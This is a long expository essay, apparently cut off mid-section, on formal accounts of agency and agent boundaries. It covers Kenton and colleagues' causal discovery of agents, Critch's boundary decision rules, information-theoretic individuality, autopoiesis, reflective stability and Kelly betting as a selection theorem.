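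The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice only with probability $p = 0.75$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left, and $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which is 0.7. Changing $p$ or $q$ can change which choice is best.

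| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, marked with a tilde, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect each other. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in flat countries as in mountainous ones. An agent violates this assumption because its decision rule depends on how other parts of the world work.

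An intervention on an ordinary variable changes a single trial, as when someone lifts the mouse into the left square once. An intervention on a mechanism changes every trial, as when someone moves the cheese permanently, so the mouse has a chance to learn about the change. To measure the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter watches many trials after it has finished learning. The method then has three steps:

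1. Find the arrows. For each pair of the six variables, hold the other four fixed, vary one of the pair, and see whether the other responds. The choice affects the position, the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, and each mechanism affects its own variable. Changes to the ice and the cheese also change the mouse's rule, which gives the arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$.
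2. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. An arrow between two mechanisms is *terminal* if it remains when the variable at its start can no longer affect anything downstream, but disappears when the variable at its end can no longer do so. Nothing is downstream of $U$, so cutting its effects changes nothing. If the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese. The arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is therefore terminal. The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is not, because a mouse that is equally likely to get cheese in either square stops responding to the ice.
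3. Label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent values) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.

In the recovered graph, $D \to X \to U$, $D$ is a decision, $X$ is an ordinary chance variable and $U$ is a utility. The experimenter did not have to label the mouse's choice as a decision beforehand.

### Variables, mechanisms and trials

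The experimenter has to supply a list of variables, and the labels depend on that list. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Someone builds the thermometer from the blueprint, and it then gives correct or incorrect readings.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
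| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These answers are compatible because each describes part of the same process, in which a designer aims for correct readings. But "decision" and "utility" are labels for positions in a model, so we cannot use them to find where a physical object ends.

The list of variables can also change the number of agents. In an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. With all the variables included, the method finds two agents, an actor that seeks a high prediction and a critic that seeks an accurate one. A coarser model of the same system has only one agent. Not every model is acceptable, though. If a modeller treats the critic as the only agent in the detailed graph,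 a standard analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues reject that conclusion, and their method avoids it by identifying the actor as an agent too.

The experimenter must also separate mechanisms from ordinary variables, and the division can depend on how long a trial lasts. Suppose a mouse changes direction after slipping twice. If each move is a trial, the mouse's decision rule changes between trials, so the method can detect that the mouse adapts. If a trial lasts all afternoon, "change direction after two slips" is part of one fixed rule, so the method may not detect the adaptation.

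Kenton and colleagues show how an arrow between mechanisms can arise from ordinary learning. Their example is a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the choice and reward in the first. If the modeller leaves out that first choice and reward, the model summarises them as a direct arrow to the policy from the mechanism that produces rewards.

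For similar reasons, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether its design process is included. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a trained policy is usually not an agent, but the process that trained it is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The resulting boundary is very different from a Markov blanket, since it extends beyond the thermostat's casing to include designers who may have finished their work years ago.

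Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Two are especially demanding. Agents must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. An animal that learns slowly or settles for a good enough result may not respond to a change that matters to it. The proof also assumes that the system is a game with definite decisions and utilities, and then shows that the method finds them. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

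Kenton and colleagues describe two failures that occur when agents and their goals do not form separate groups. The method treats a person and a robot assistant with a shared goal as a single agent, much as Zarncke's program merged agents that interacted closely. The method also overlooks an agent that can serve its goal only by changing how another agent behaves.

Where the method works, it identifies an agent's inputs and outputs. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent uses, and the decision is what the agent does. The graph represents the agent's interior only as a decision rule, so it doesn't show what the agent is made of or where it is.

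### Worlds with local rules

One way to avoid choosing variables is to start with a world whose basic parts are all alike. Lewandowski and colleagues use worlds made of cells, each containing one of finitely many symbols. At any moment, all but finitely many cells are blank. A fixed rule updates the cells at each step. The world must be *computationally universal*, meaning it can run any algorithm, and therefore any agent that is a program. It must also be *uniformly local*, meaning every cell follows the same rule and depends only on itself and a finite set of other cells.

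A finite region $F$ then has a boundary $b(F)$, which consists of the outside cells that can affect it in one step. Its next state is a function of its present state and the present state of its boundary:

$$F' = T_F\big(F,\, b(F)\big).$$

Lewandowski and colleagues call this a *boundaried Markov process*. The boundary's next state depends on cells farther out, so the function does not predict it. To predict the region $k$ steps ahead, we therefore need a wider boundary, $b^k(F)$.

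For example, in Conway's Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The boundary of a cell for one step is its eight neighbours, and for $k$ steps it is all the other cells in the square of width $2k+1$ centred on it.

| Steps ahead | Boundary of one cell | Boundary of a 10 × 10 square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 cells | 44 cells |
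| 2 | 24 cells | 96 cells |
| 10 | 440 cells | 800 cells |

When we recorded the coins only at every second step, a perfect boundary appeared to leak. In a local world, a thicker boundary can compensate for longer steps.

Lewandowski and colleagues call the agent's three sets of cells an automaton. With $V$ for the internal cells, $P$ for the input cells and $A$ for the output cells, its rules are

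$$V' = u(P, V), \qquad A' = \pi(P, V),$$

where the prime now means $k$ steps later. Their Proposition 2, which equates such an automaton with a policy facing a POMDP, requires the input cells to be exactly the boundary of the internal cells, so that $b^k(V) = P$.

The proof is short. The condition makes the automaton a boundaried Markov process. Lewandowski and colleagues then take the whole world as the POMDP's state, $P$ as the observation and $A$ as the action. Finally, $u$ and $\pi$ satisfy the definition of a policy with memory.

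The state in this POMDP includes the automaton itself, and it already determines what the automaton will do and what will happen next. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can take different actions in the same state. To ask what would follow from a different action here, we have to intervene by overwriting the output cells. The same difficulty arose with the agent that was certain to take the five-dollar note.

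A more serious problem for deriving a boundary is that the proposition applies to every finite region. For any 10 × 10 square in the Game of Life, $V$ can be its 100 cells, $P$ the 44 cells around it, and $A$ the outermost layer of $V$. The outputs have to be inside the square because cells in the surrounding ring also depend on cells farther out. The condition then holds automatically, and both $u$ and $\pi$ are just the rule of the game, so even an empty square qualifies as a policy with memory interacting with a POMDP.

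The construction therefore does not show which regions contain agents, and Lewandowski and colleagues do not claim that it does. They take the automaton as given to help explain why an agent inside a larger world always has limited capacity. They mention the Game of Life only to show that such worlds exist, and do not suggest programming an agent in it.

Their measure of learning, called *interactivity*, might help to rank regions, although they do not propose this use. It is

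$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

where "future" and "past" are sequences of the automaton's inputs and outputs, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable. An empty square scores close to zero because its future is simple. Random noise also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

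A region can score high on interactivity even if it ignores its surroundings and only plays a recording on a loop. Suppose it repeats the same 1,000 random bits indefinitely. Describing the next cycle takes about 1,000 bits without the past and almost none with it, so interactivity over one cycle is about 1,000 bits. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude this region because the loop would continue unchanged whatever its outputs caused. $K$ also can't be computed exactly in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors as a substitute in their experiments.

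### One learner, several boundaries

In reinforcement learning, the boundary can also move within a single machine. According to Jiang, this changes the optimal policy and its value, but not the expected return of a fixed policy from a given distribution of starting states.

For example, suppose a player in a computer game can either call a coin toss, which pays 1 if the call is right and 0 if it is wrong, or take a guaranteed 0.6. A pseudorandom number generator in the computer's memory determines the toss.

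| What the agent observes | Best policy | Value of best policy | Value of always calling heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, including the generator | Call the toss correctly | 1 | 0.5 |
| Screen only | Take the certain payment | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This difference matters when one program learns from another. Some planning programs copy the computer's entire memory to try out possible moves. In this game, such a program would call every toss correctly and never take the certain payment. A learner that sees only the screen would see heads and tails called in no apparent pattern, with no hint that its own best option is to take the payment. Jiang warns more generally that demonstrations from an optimal policy can be completely useless to a learner that has less information.

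The same example shows why intervention still requires a boundary. Some methods for checking a value estimate require the researcher to return to the same state and see what happens again. The coin lands the same way if we restore the whole memory, but it may land differently if we only recreate the earlier screens and actions. We therefore have to decide what "the same state" includes before we can run the experiment. Kenton and colleagues similarly need a clear procedure for setting and measuring each variable and mechanism.

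Physical boundaries can move too. According to Abel and colleagues, Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?* makes this point about Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Gupta's *The Agent-Environment Boundary* suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. For example, a beginner may at first observe the movement of the stick's tip and, with practice, come to control it.

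Jiang's boundary can move without any change in what the learner does, so watching the learner cannot reveal where the boundary belongs. In Gupta's case, the agent itself has changed, and an experiment could detect its greater control.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency as a whole depends on a frame, and that the boundary is only one part of that frame. They use a four-condition definition of agency, based mainly on work by Xabier Barandiaran and others, and claim that each condition requires an arbitrary choice.

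| Condition | What we have to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What belongs to the system | A person with or without a stick |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to use | A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy that responds to its inputs |

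On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' acknowledgement that what the method discovers depends on the choice of variables. They claim that one choice can reveal an agent where another reveals none. For example, a thermostat counts as an agent only if the model includes its design. But the two models also describe different systems, the device alone and the device with its designers, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

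The argument about goals is less convincing when experiments are possible. It relies on a known problem in inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all policies are equally good, so this reward is consistent with anything a system does. Abel and colleagues mention that rewards are underdetermined *without intervention*, and Kenton and colleagues' test provides an intervention. If we rewire the heater, the broken thermostat does not change its output, so we have no reason to think it has a goal. However, a working thermostat also fails, so the test does not distinguish the two unless we include the designers, and whether we include them again depends on where we draw the boundary.

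The argument about adaptation is stronger. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so whether it adapts depends on whether adaptation means any change in output or only a change in the policy. Kenton and colleagues require a change in the policy, but whether one has occurred can depend on how long a trial lasts, as the mouse that turns back after two slips shows.

Even so, dependence on a frame does not make agency arbitrary. In physics, an object's speed depends on the frame of reference, but exact rules convert speeds from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Agency has partial parallels. The expected return of a fixed policy is the same under all of Jiang's boundaries, and the two smaller thermometer models follow from the largest once we drop a variable. A general theory would need such conversion rules for agents. Kenton and colleagues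 leave to future work how a graph of agents changes when a modeller removes variables.

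## Decision rules that keep themselves true

Kenton and colleagues find an agent by changing the world and checking whether the agent's decision rule changes too. Critch's definition of a living system relies instead on a rule that stays the same. Its fourth clause requires the viscera and boundary to make decisions that keep all four clauses true, including the fourth itself. The definition needs this clause to distinguish an organism from an empty patch of grid cells, which the first three clauses cannot do.

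### The rule and its error

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a *decision rule* as a function

$$r : V \times A \times P \to \Delta(V \times A).$$

The decision rule takes the present viscera and boundary and gives a probability distribution over the next viscera and active boundary ($\Delta$ means "distributions over"). It ignores the environment, but the system's actual behavior may depend on it, so we write the true probabilities as $T(v', a' \mid v, a, p, e)$.

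The *description error* is how badly $r$ predicts $T$. One of Critch's two suggested measures is the average KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{DErr}(r) = \big\langle D\big(T(\cdot \mid V,A,P,E)\,\|\,r(\cdot \mid V,A,P)\big)\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the states that occur. The other is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss costs less than a wild one. Both are zero when the rule matches the truth, and neither measures how well the system decides. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies may follow a rule with no description error at all.

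For a period from time $\sigma$ to time $\tau$, Critch aggregates the errors of the single steps:

$$\mathrm{ADE}_{\sigma,\tau}(r_\theta) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{\sigma \le t < \tau} \mathrm{DErr}(T_t, r_\theta).$$

The rule is a *good fit* for the period if the result is small. The subscript $\theta$ identifies one rule in a family, such as all the rules a neural network can compute with different weights. One rule in the family might be to update beliefs from $P$, store them in $V$ and choose an action that is good enough. Critch leaves the choice of family open.

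If a rule has no error, the boundary has no infiltration. When $T(\cdot \mid v,a,p,e)$ equals $r(\cdot \mid v,a,p)$ for every $e$, the distribution of the next viscera and active boundary doesn't depend on the environment once $V$, $A$ and $P$ are known. Infiltration measures the information the environment adds to a prediction already based on $V$, $A$ and $P$, so it is zero.

Critch also defines a *situation rule* for the environment, which predicts the next $P$ and $E$ from the present $A$, $P$ and $E$ and ignores the viscera. The rule works well when exfiltration is low. A living system has a niche if some situation rule stays accurate, which Critch takes to mean that the environment is "sufficiently hospitable". But an environment can be predictable without being hospitable. A furnace, for example, is easy to predict but destroys almost anything we put in it. So hospitality must come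 from requiring both rules to stay accurate together.

### A definition that refers to itself

The fourth clause defines a living system partly by its tendency to go on being one. To see whether this is a problem, let $C$ be the set of states in which the boundary is sound and $L$ the set of states in which the system is alive. If we leave out chance, the clause says that

$$w \in L \quad\text{exactly when}\quad w \in C \text{ and the next state is in } L.$$

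Suppose a system can be healthy, dying or dead. A healthy system stays healthy, a dying one has a sound boundary now but is dead at the next step, and a dead one has no boundary and stays dead. The condition holds if $L$ contains only the healthy state. It also holds if $L$ is empty, so the condition alone does not determine whether any state counts as alive. We can fix this by taking $L$ to be the largest set that satisfies the condition, which contains every state from which the boundary stays sound forever.

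Critch's formula avoids the problem differently. We first fix a rule and a period, then measure the error, and the calculation doesn't refer to itself. The circularity is therefore harmless, and it lets the definition apply to a finite life.

However, the formula leaves out the causal meaning of "perpetuate", because a good fit shows only that the rule stayed accurate. Critch infers from a good fit that the system makes "sufficiently self-preserving choices", but something else may be preserving the system, as guards preserve a vase in a museum. To test the causal claim, we would have to replace the system's outputs for a while and see whether the rule fails later. If a cat's legs moved at random for a month, it would starve, and "look for food when hungry" would no longer describe it.

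### What the clause adds to infiltration

With KL divergence as the error, there is an exact relation between a rule's error and the leak. Let $\bar T(v', a' \mid v, a, p)$ be the average of $T$ over the environments that occur together with $v$, $a$ and $p$. This is the best prediction that ignores the environment. For any rule $r$,

$$\log\frac{T}{r} = \log\frac{T}{\bar T} + \log\frac{\bar T}{r}.$$

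Averaging both sides gives

$$\mathrm{DErr}(r) = I\big((V',A');E \mid V,A,P\big) + \big\langle D(\bar T \,\|\, r)\big\rangle.$$

The first term on the right is the infiltration for that step. The second is the rule's own misfit, which is never negative and is zero when $r = \bar T$. So at a single step, the best possible rule's error equals the infiltration.

The coin example confirms this. When the interior copies $E$ with probability 0.1 and $P$ otherwise, the best rule predicts that $V'$ will match $P$ with probability 0.95. If the two coins match, $V'$ is certain to match $P$, and the error is $\log_2(1/0.95) = 0.074$ bits. If they differ, the true probability is 0.9, and the error is

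$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.95} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.05} = 0.030 \text{ bits}.$$

Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.052 bits, the same as the infiltration. A rule that predicts a match with probability 0.99 has a further misfit of 0.060 bits. The rule "always copy $P$" has an infinite error because it assigns zero probability to something that happens. Its Wasserstein error is only 0.05 (counting the distance between 0 and 1 as 1), so the choice of measure affects which rules count as approximately right.

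The relation also limits what Critch can say about boundaries that open. He describes two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA, and argues that the exchange does not violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey opens it according to its own rule. The rule can include the decision to open, but it cannot predict what arrives. If 1,000 bits of unfamiliar DNA enter the viscera without first passing through $P$, every possible rule has an error of at least 1,000 bits at that step. Averaged over a million steps, 1,000 bits is only 0.001 bits per step, so the rule still fits well. If we instead take the maximum error over all steps, the error is at least 1,000 bits and the rule no longer fits.

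So if every rule is allowed, the clause adds nothing to infiltration at a single step. It can add something in two ways. We can restrict the family of rules, or we can require one rule to hold for the whole period. If we aggregate by averaging, the best single rule has the error

$$\text{average infiltration} + I\big((V',A');\,t \mid V,A,P\big),$$

where $t$ is a moment picked at random from the period. The second term is the cost of not being allowed to change rules.

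Suppose the environment contains a switch that is up for 50 steps and then down for 50. The interior copies $P$ while the switch is up and does the opposite while it is down, and $P$ is an independent fair coin flip at each step. Infiltration is zero throughout, because the switch's position is certain at every step and knowing it adds no information. But no single rule can do better than guessing, so its error is 1 bit per step. Requiring a single rule therefore reveals an influence that infiltration does not measure. If $V$ includes the switch, the rule can use its position but not predict when it will move, and the error falls to about 0.07 bits per step. If $V$ also includes the timer that moves the switch, the error falls to zero.

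A rule can meet this requirement without describing an agent. Critch's world has the same law of change at every moment, and the viscera in it contain every physical detail. If the interior depends only on $V$, $A$ and $P$, then "do what physics does" is a single rule that always fits. It describes a cat before and after its death, as long as the skin stays intact. In the Game of Life, the rules of the game fit the interior of an empty square perfectly. Whether the requirement picks out agents therefore depends mostly on the restricted family, which has to include rules like "look for food when hungry" and leave out "do what physics does".

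### The rock

Restricting the family to simple rules does not exclude a rock, because "stay as you are" is about as simple as a rule can be. Suppose that once in a million steps an unpredictable blow from outside bypasses the rock's surface and breaks it. The infiltration is then at most $h(10^{-6})$, or 0.00002 bits, which is over 2,000 times less than in the coin example. The rule even seems to perpetuate itself, since a rock that stays as it is will go on following the rule.

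Requiring the rule to respond to what comes through $P$ would not exclude a rock, because the inside of a rock warms up when the sun heats its surface. It works better to take "perpetuate" literally and require the outputs to help keep the rule accurate. A rock fails this test. If we replace its outputs for a moment, say by scratching it, the scratched rock also stays as it is, so the rule remains accurate whatever the rock does. A flame still passes, because it goes out if it gives off no heat for a moment.

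### Whether information helps a system survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, intervene on what a system knows about its surroundings. Let $X$ be the system and $Y$ its environment. They measure how well the system survives until time $\tau$ by its *viability*, $-H(X_\tau)$, where $H$ is entropy. The reason is that a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in, and it can't do so reliably if its entropy is high. They then break the initial correlations between system and environment by replacing $p(x_0, y_0)$ with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, let both run as usual, and compare:

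$$\text{value of information} = H(X_\tau^{\text{scrambled}}) - H(X_\tau^{\text{actual}}).$$

They explicitly give the rock a value close to zero, because rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane also scores low, because one moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later. A bird that remembers where it hid food scores high, because it is more likely to starve if moved to a strange forest. The value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, because the bacterium would do better with its information scrambled.

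In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one. That knowledge amounts to $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of information. Scrambling all of it raises the agent's final entropy by 22.1 bits, because an agent that doesn't eat in time enters a disordered "death" state. But the agent can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in the middle or at the right end, which takes 1.37 bits. They call this *semantic information*.

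The result for the rock depends on which rocks and places we consider. Suppose half of all rocks are salt in dry places and half are granite in wet places. Reassigning the rocks to these places at random puts half of the salt in wet places, where it dissolves. If dissolved salt is equally likely to be in any of $2^{80}$ arrangements, the final entropy rises from 1 bit to $1.5 + 80/4 = 21.5$ bits. The value of information is 20.5 bits, nearly as much as for the agent that looks for food, although the salt does not use the information.

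A second version of the test handles this case by leaving the starting conditions unchanged and scrambling the information the system acquires over time, measured by transfer entropy. In the salt example, the kind of rock already reveals whether the place is wet, so the rock acquires no new information and scores zero. A bacterium following a trail of food scores high because it depends on a steady supply of new information.

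Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy is an imperfect sign of survival. For example, a dead creature has very low entropy if it always freezes into the same state. Their test also assumes a boundary, since the scientist first divides the world into $X$ and $Y$ and the division stays fixed. They suggest searching for the division and timescale that give the highest score, which would turn the test into a way to find agents, but they leave this to future work.

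### Information carried into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, start without a preferred division. They define an individual as a collection of variables that carries information from its past into its future, and they measure this in more than one way:

$$\text{organismal} = I(X';X) \qquad \text{colonial} = I(X';X \mid Y)$$
$$\text{environmental determination} = I(X';Y \mid X)$$

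The first is how well the system's present state predicts its next state. The second is how much that present state adds to the prediction once we know the environment, and the third is how much the environment adds once we know the system's present state. The third has the same form as infiltration but also counts ordinary sensing through $P$.

| System | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
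| Unchanging rock with one of $2^{1000}$ equally likely shapes | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Salt in dry places, granite in wet ones (recording only the kind of rock) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Bit that copies a fresh coin | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Random bit that flips whenever a fresh coin lands heads | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The rock gets the highest possible score on both measures of individuality. Krakauer and colleagues say that a system with no environmental determination is not really adaptive, but that concerns the third measure and does not lower the other two. They also subtract the colonial score from the organismal score. The difference is high if the system already contains information about its surroundings. It is zero for the ordinary rock and 1 bit for the salt and granite.

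The scores also don't show where a rock ends. Adding variables to the system never lowers the organismal or colonial score, and two such rocks together score 2,000 bits. Krakauer and colleagues accept that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* restates the criterion more strictly. A subsystem is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if any addition makes the prediction worse. "Better" can't refer to the total amount of information, because adding variables never lowers it. If it refers to the *fraction* of the future that the past predicts, a whole rock and each of its halves score 1, so the rock is not an individual.

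An earlier version of the theory, also called *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), also requires robustness. An individual should have mechanisms that monitor its internal state and correct deviations, as a body does with its temperature. Krakauer and colleagues say this self-preserving quality helps distinguish biological things from merely physical ones. The requirement would exclude a rock, which does not repair a chip. They give no formula for robustness.

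*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) develops the idea with interventions. One condition is that changes to a region carry forward. If we replace the region's contents, then for at least three quarters of the possible replacements, we must be able to tell from the contents of a later region which replacement we made, up to a few bits. Information alone cannot distinguish two identical rocks, but this condition can, because a scratch on one never appears on the other.

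However, this condition favours rocks over things that repair themselves. In the Game of Life, a square of four live cells surrounded by dead ones, known as a block, never changes. If we kill one of its cells, the other three bring it back at the next step, and if we kill two or more, the rest die. There are sixteen ways to fill the four cells. Five lead to the full block and eleven leave no live cells, so of the 4 bits in a random replacement, only 0.9 carry forward. In a world where every cell keeps its state, all 4 bits do. Self-repair erases the traces that Doubrovinski's condition requires, so the condition conflicts with the 2014 requirement of robustness.

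### Parts that produce one another

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system *autopoietic* if its processes produce the parts that carry out those same processes, including the parts that form its boundary. We can draw this as a graph with an arrow from each part to every part it helps to produce. The system is closed if every part has an arrow coming in from another part. In a cell, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can work. A rock's atoms hold each other in place, but none of them produces another, so a rock is not closed in this sense.

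In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) add a requirement about time. The structures that channel a system's processes, such as enzymes and membranes, must wear out and be replaced from within, at different speeds, while matter flows through the system. The arrangement must also be precarious, meaning that it would fall apart if the replacement stopped. They reject persistence as a test because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all persist. The flame is the hardest to exclude, since its heat vaporises fuel and the burning vapour produces more heat. But heat and vapour are not structures that channel a process as a membrane does.

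The roboticist and cognitive scientist Randall Beer has analysed patterns in the Game of Life as autopoietic systems. His best-known example is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally every four steps. Because each cell's next state depends on its neighbours, the glider's cells at each step produce its cells at the next. The same is true of the block, in which each cell stays alive because of the other three.

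The block is the closest thing to a rock in the Game of Life, but it counts as producing itself because nothing in that world lasts without help. An atom in a rock continues to exist on its own, while a live cell needs its neighbours at every step. Whether a static object counts as producing itself therefore depends on which changes happen automatically under the basic laws. López-Díaz and Gershenson would probably exclude both the block and the glider, because no matter flows through either.

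Unlike the two information-based tests, closure suggests where the boundary lies. The parts that produce one another are inside, and everything else is outside. But this can include too much. Flowers feed bees and bees pollinate flowers, so the rule could put both inside one boundary. Closure is also a better test for life than for agency. A chess program fails it because it does not produce the computer it runs on, yet the program plainly makes decisions. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, regeneration from within gives a system *autonomy*, but agency also requires the system to anticipate possible futures and use what it anticipates to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.

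### Rules that an agent would choose to keep

A decision rule can also persist because the agent that uses it would choose to keep it. Decision theorists call such a rule *reflectively stable*. Reflective stability differs from a good fit. Causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects, is the usual example of a rule that isn't reflectively stable.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the closed box. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the agent can rewrite its own rule before the predictor examines it.

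| Rule the agent has when examined | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take only the closed box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |

The rewrite happens before the prediction and affects it, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite. The rule therefore recommends its own replacement.

Whether this also spoils the fit depends on whether the agent can rewrite itself. If it can't, it will go on taking both boxes, and causal decision theory will describe it accurately for as long as it exists. Conversely, a rescuer whose rule is to save as many lives as possible may have no reason to want a different rule, but may still die by following it.

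| | Would keep its rule | Would replace its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule stays accurate** | Agent that takes only the closed box | Causal decision theorist that cannot rewrite itself |
| **Rule stops being accurate** | Rescuer who dies saving others | Causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself |

The rock does not belong in the table, because "stay as you are" does not compare rules. Reflective stability therefore excludes rocks, but also bacteria and most other living things.

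A decision rule that keeps itself true is hard to achieve even for an agent that reasons perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 work on *tiling agents* studies agents that build successors like themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe within some formal theory. To trust a successor that uses the same theory, it would have to prove that whatever the theory proves is true. The logician Martin Löb's theorem shows that a theory can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it already proves. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. The agent can approve a successor with a weaker theory, which can approve a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before. A bacterium avoids the difficulty because it copies itself without proving anything,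 and its rule can stay accurate for many generations.

Newcomb's problem also raises the question of where the agent's boundary is. A predictor that scans the agent's viscera causes exfiltration, so no situation rule can describe that predictor well, but one that has only watched the agent's past behaviour causes none. *Functional decision theory*, proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in 2017, recommends taking only the closed box because it treats the agent's choice and the predictor's model of that choice as the same calculation. In Critch's account, such an agent draws its boundary around everything that runs the same function, including part of the predictor. Critch points out that the agent still has to decide which algorithms count as the same one and what their inputs and outputs are, so the boundary problem remains but is no longer about physical space.

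## What selection theorems prove about agents

A decision rule can last because its own outputs keep it accurate, or become common because systems that follow it outcompete systems that don't. If competition favours systems with goals, beliefs and channels for sensing and acting, we have a reason to expect agents with those parts instead of assuming them. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes a research programme to find such reasons.

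### The type signature of an agent

In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature because both turn a number into a number. Wentworth divides the type signature of an agent into three questions:

- **Representation.** What are the agent's parts, and which mathematical objects describe them? A goal might be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, or it might be something else.
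- **Interfaces.** What passes between the parts, and between the agent and its environment?
- **Embedding.** How do these abstract parts correspond to the physical system, such as a brain or a computer?

The boundary of an agent falls under interfaces and embedding.

A selection theorem takes a class of environments and a criterion that decides which systems survive, and concludes what the survivors are like. The criterion could come from evolution, the training of an AI system, or profit in a market. Wentworth notes that these theorems usually assume part of an agent's type signature, often implicitly, and derive the rest.

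In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner doubted that there is one correct signature, since we might describe the same person's beliefs as propositions for one purpose and as probabilities for another. Wentworth replied that the system limits our choice. If a forecaster thinks a quantity is equally likely to be near 0 or near 100, a best guess of 50 with a margin of error misrepresents the forecast.

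### Kelly betting

The clearest selection theorem is a rule for gamblers that John Kelly published in 1956. A bettor faces a long series of independent bets at even odds and wins each with probability 0.6. The bettor stakes the same fraction $f$ of their wealth on each bet, so a win multiplies their wealth by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$.

The logarithm of a product is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average growth of log wealth per round therefore approaches

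$$g(f) = 0.6\log(1+f) + 0.4\log(1-f).$$

Its slope, $0.6/(1+f) - 0.4/(1-f)$, is zero at $f = 0.2$, so the best stake is 20%.

| Stake | Average wealth multiplies each round by | Growth of log wealth per round (nats) | Typical wealth after 1,000 rounds, starting from £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.015 | £3.4 million |
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.020 | £560 million |
| 40% | 1.08 | −0.002 | £0.09 |
| 100% | 1.20 | Minus infinity | Nothing |

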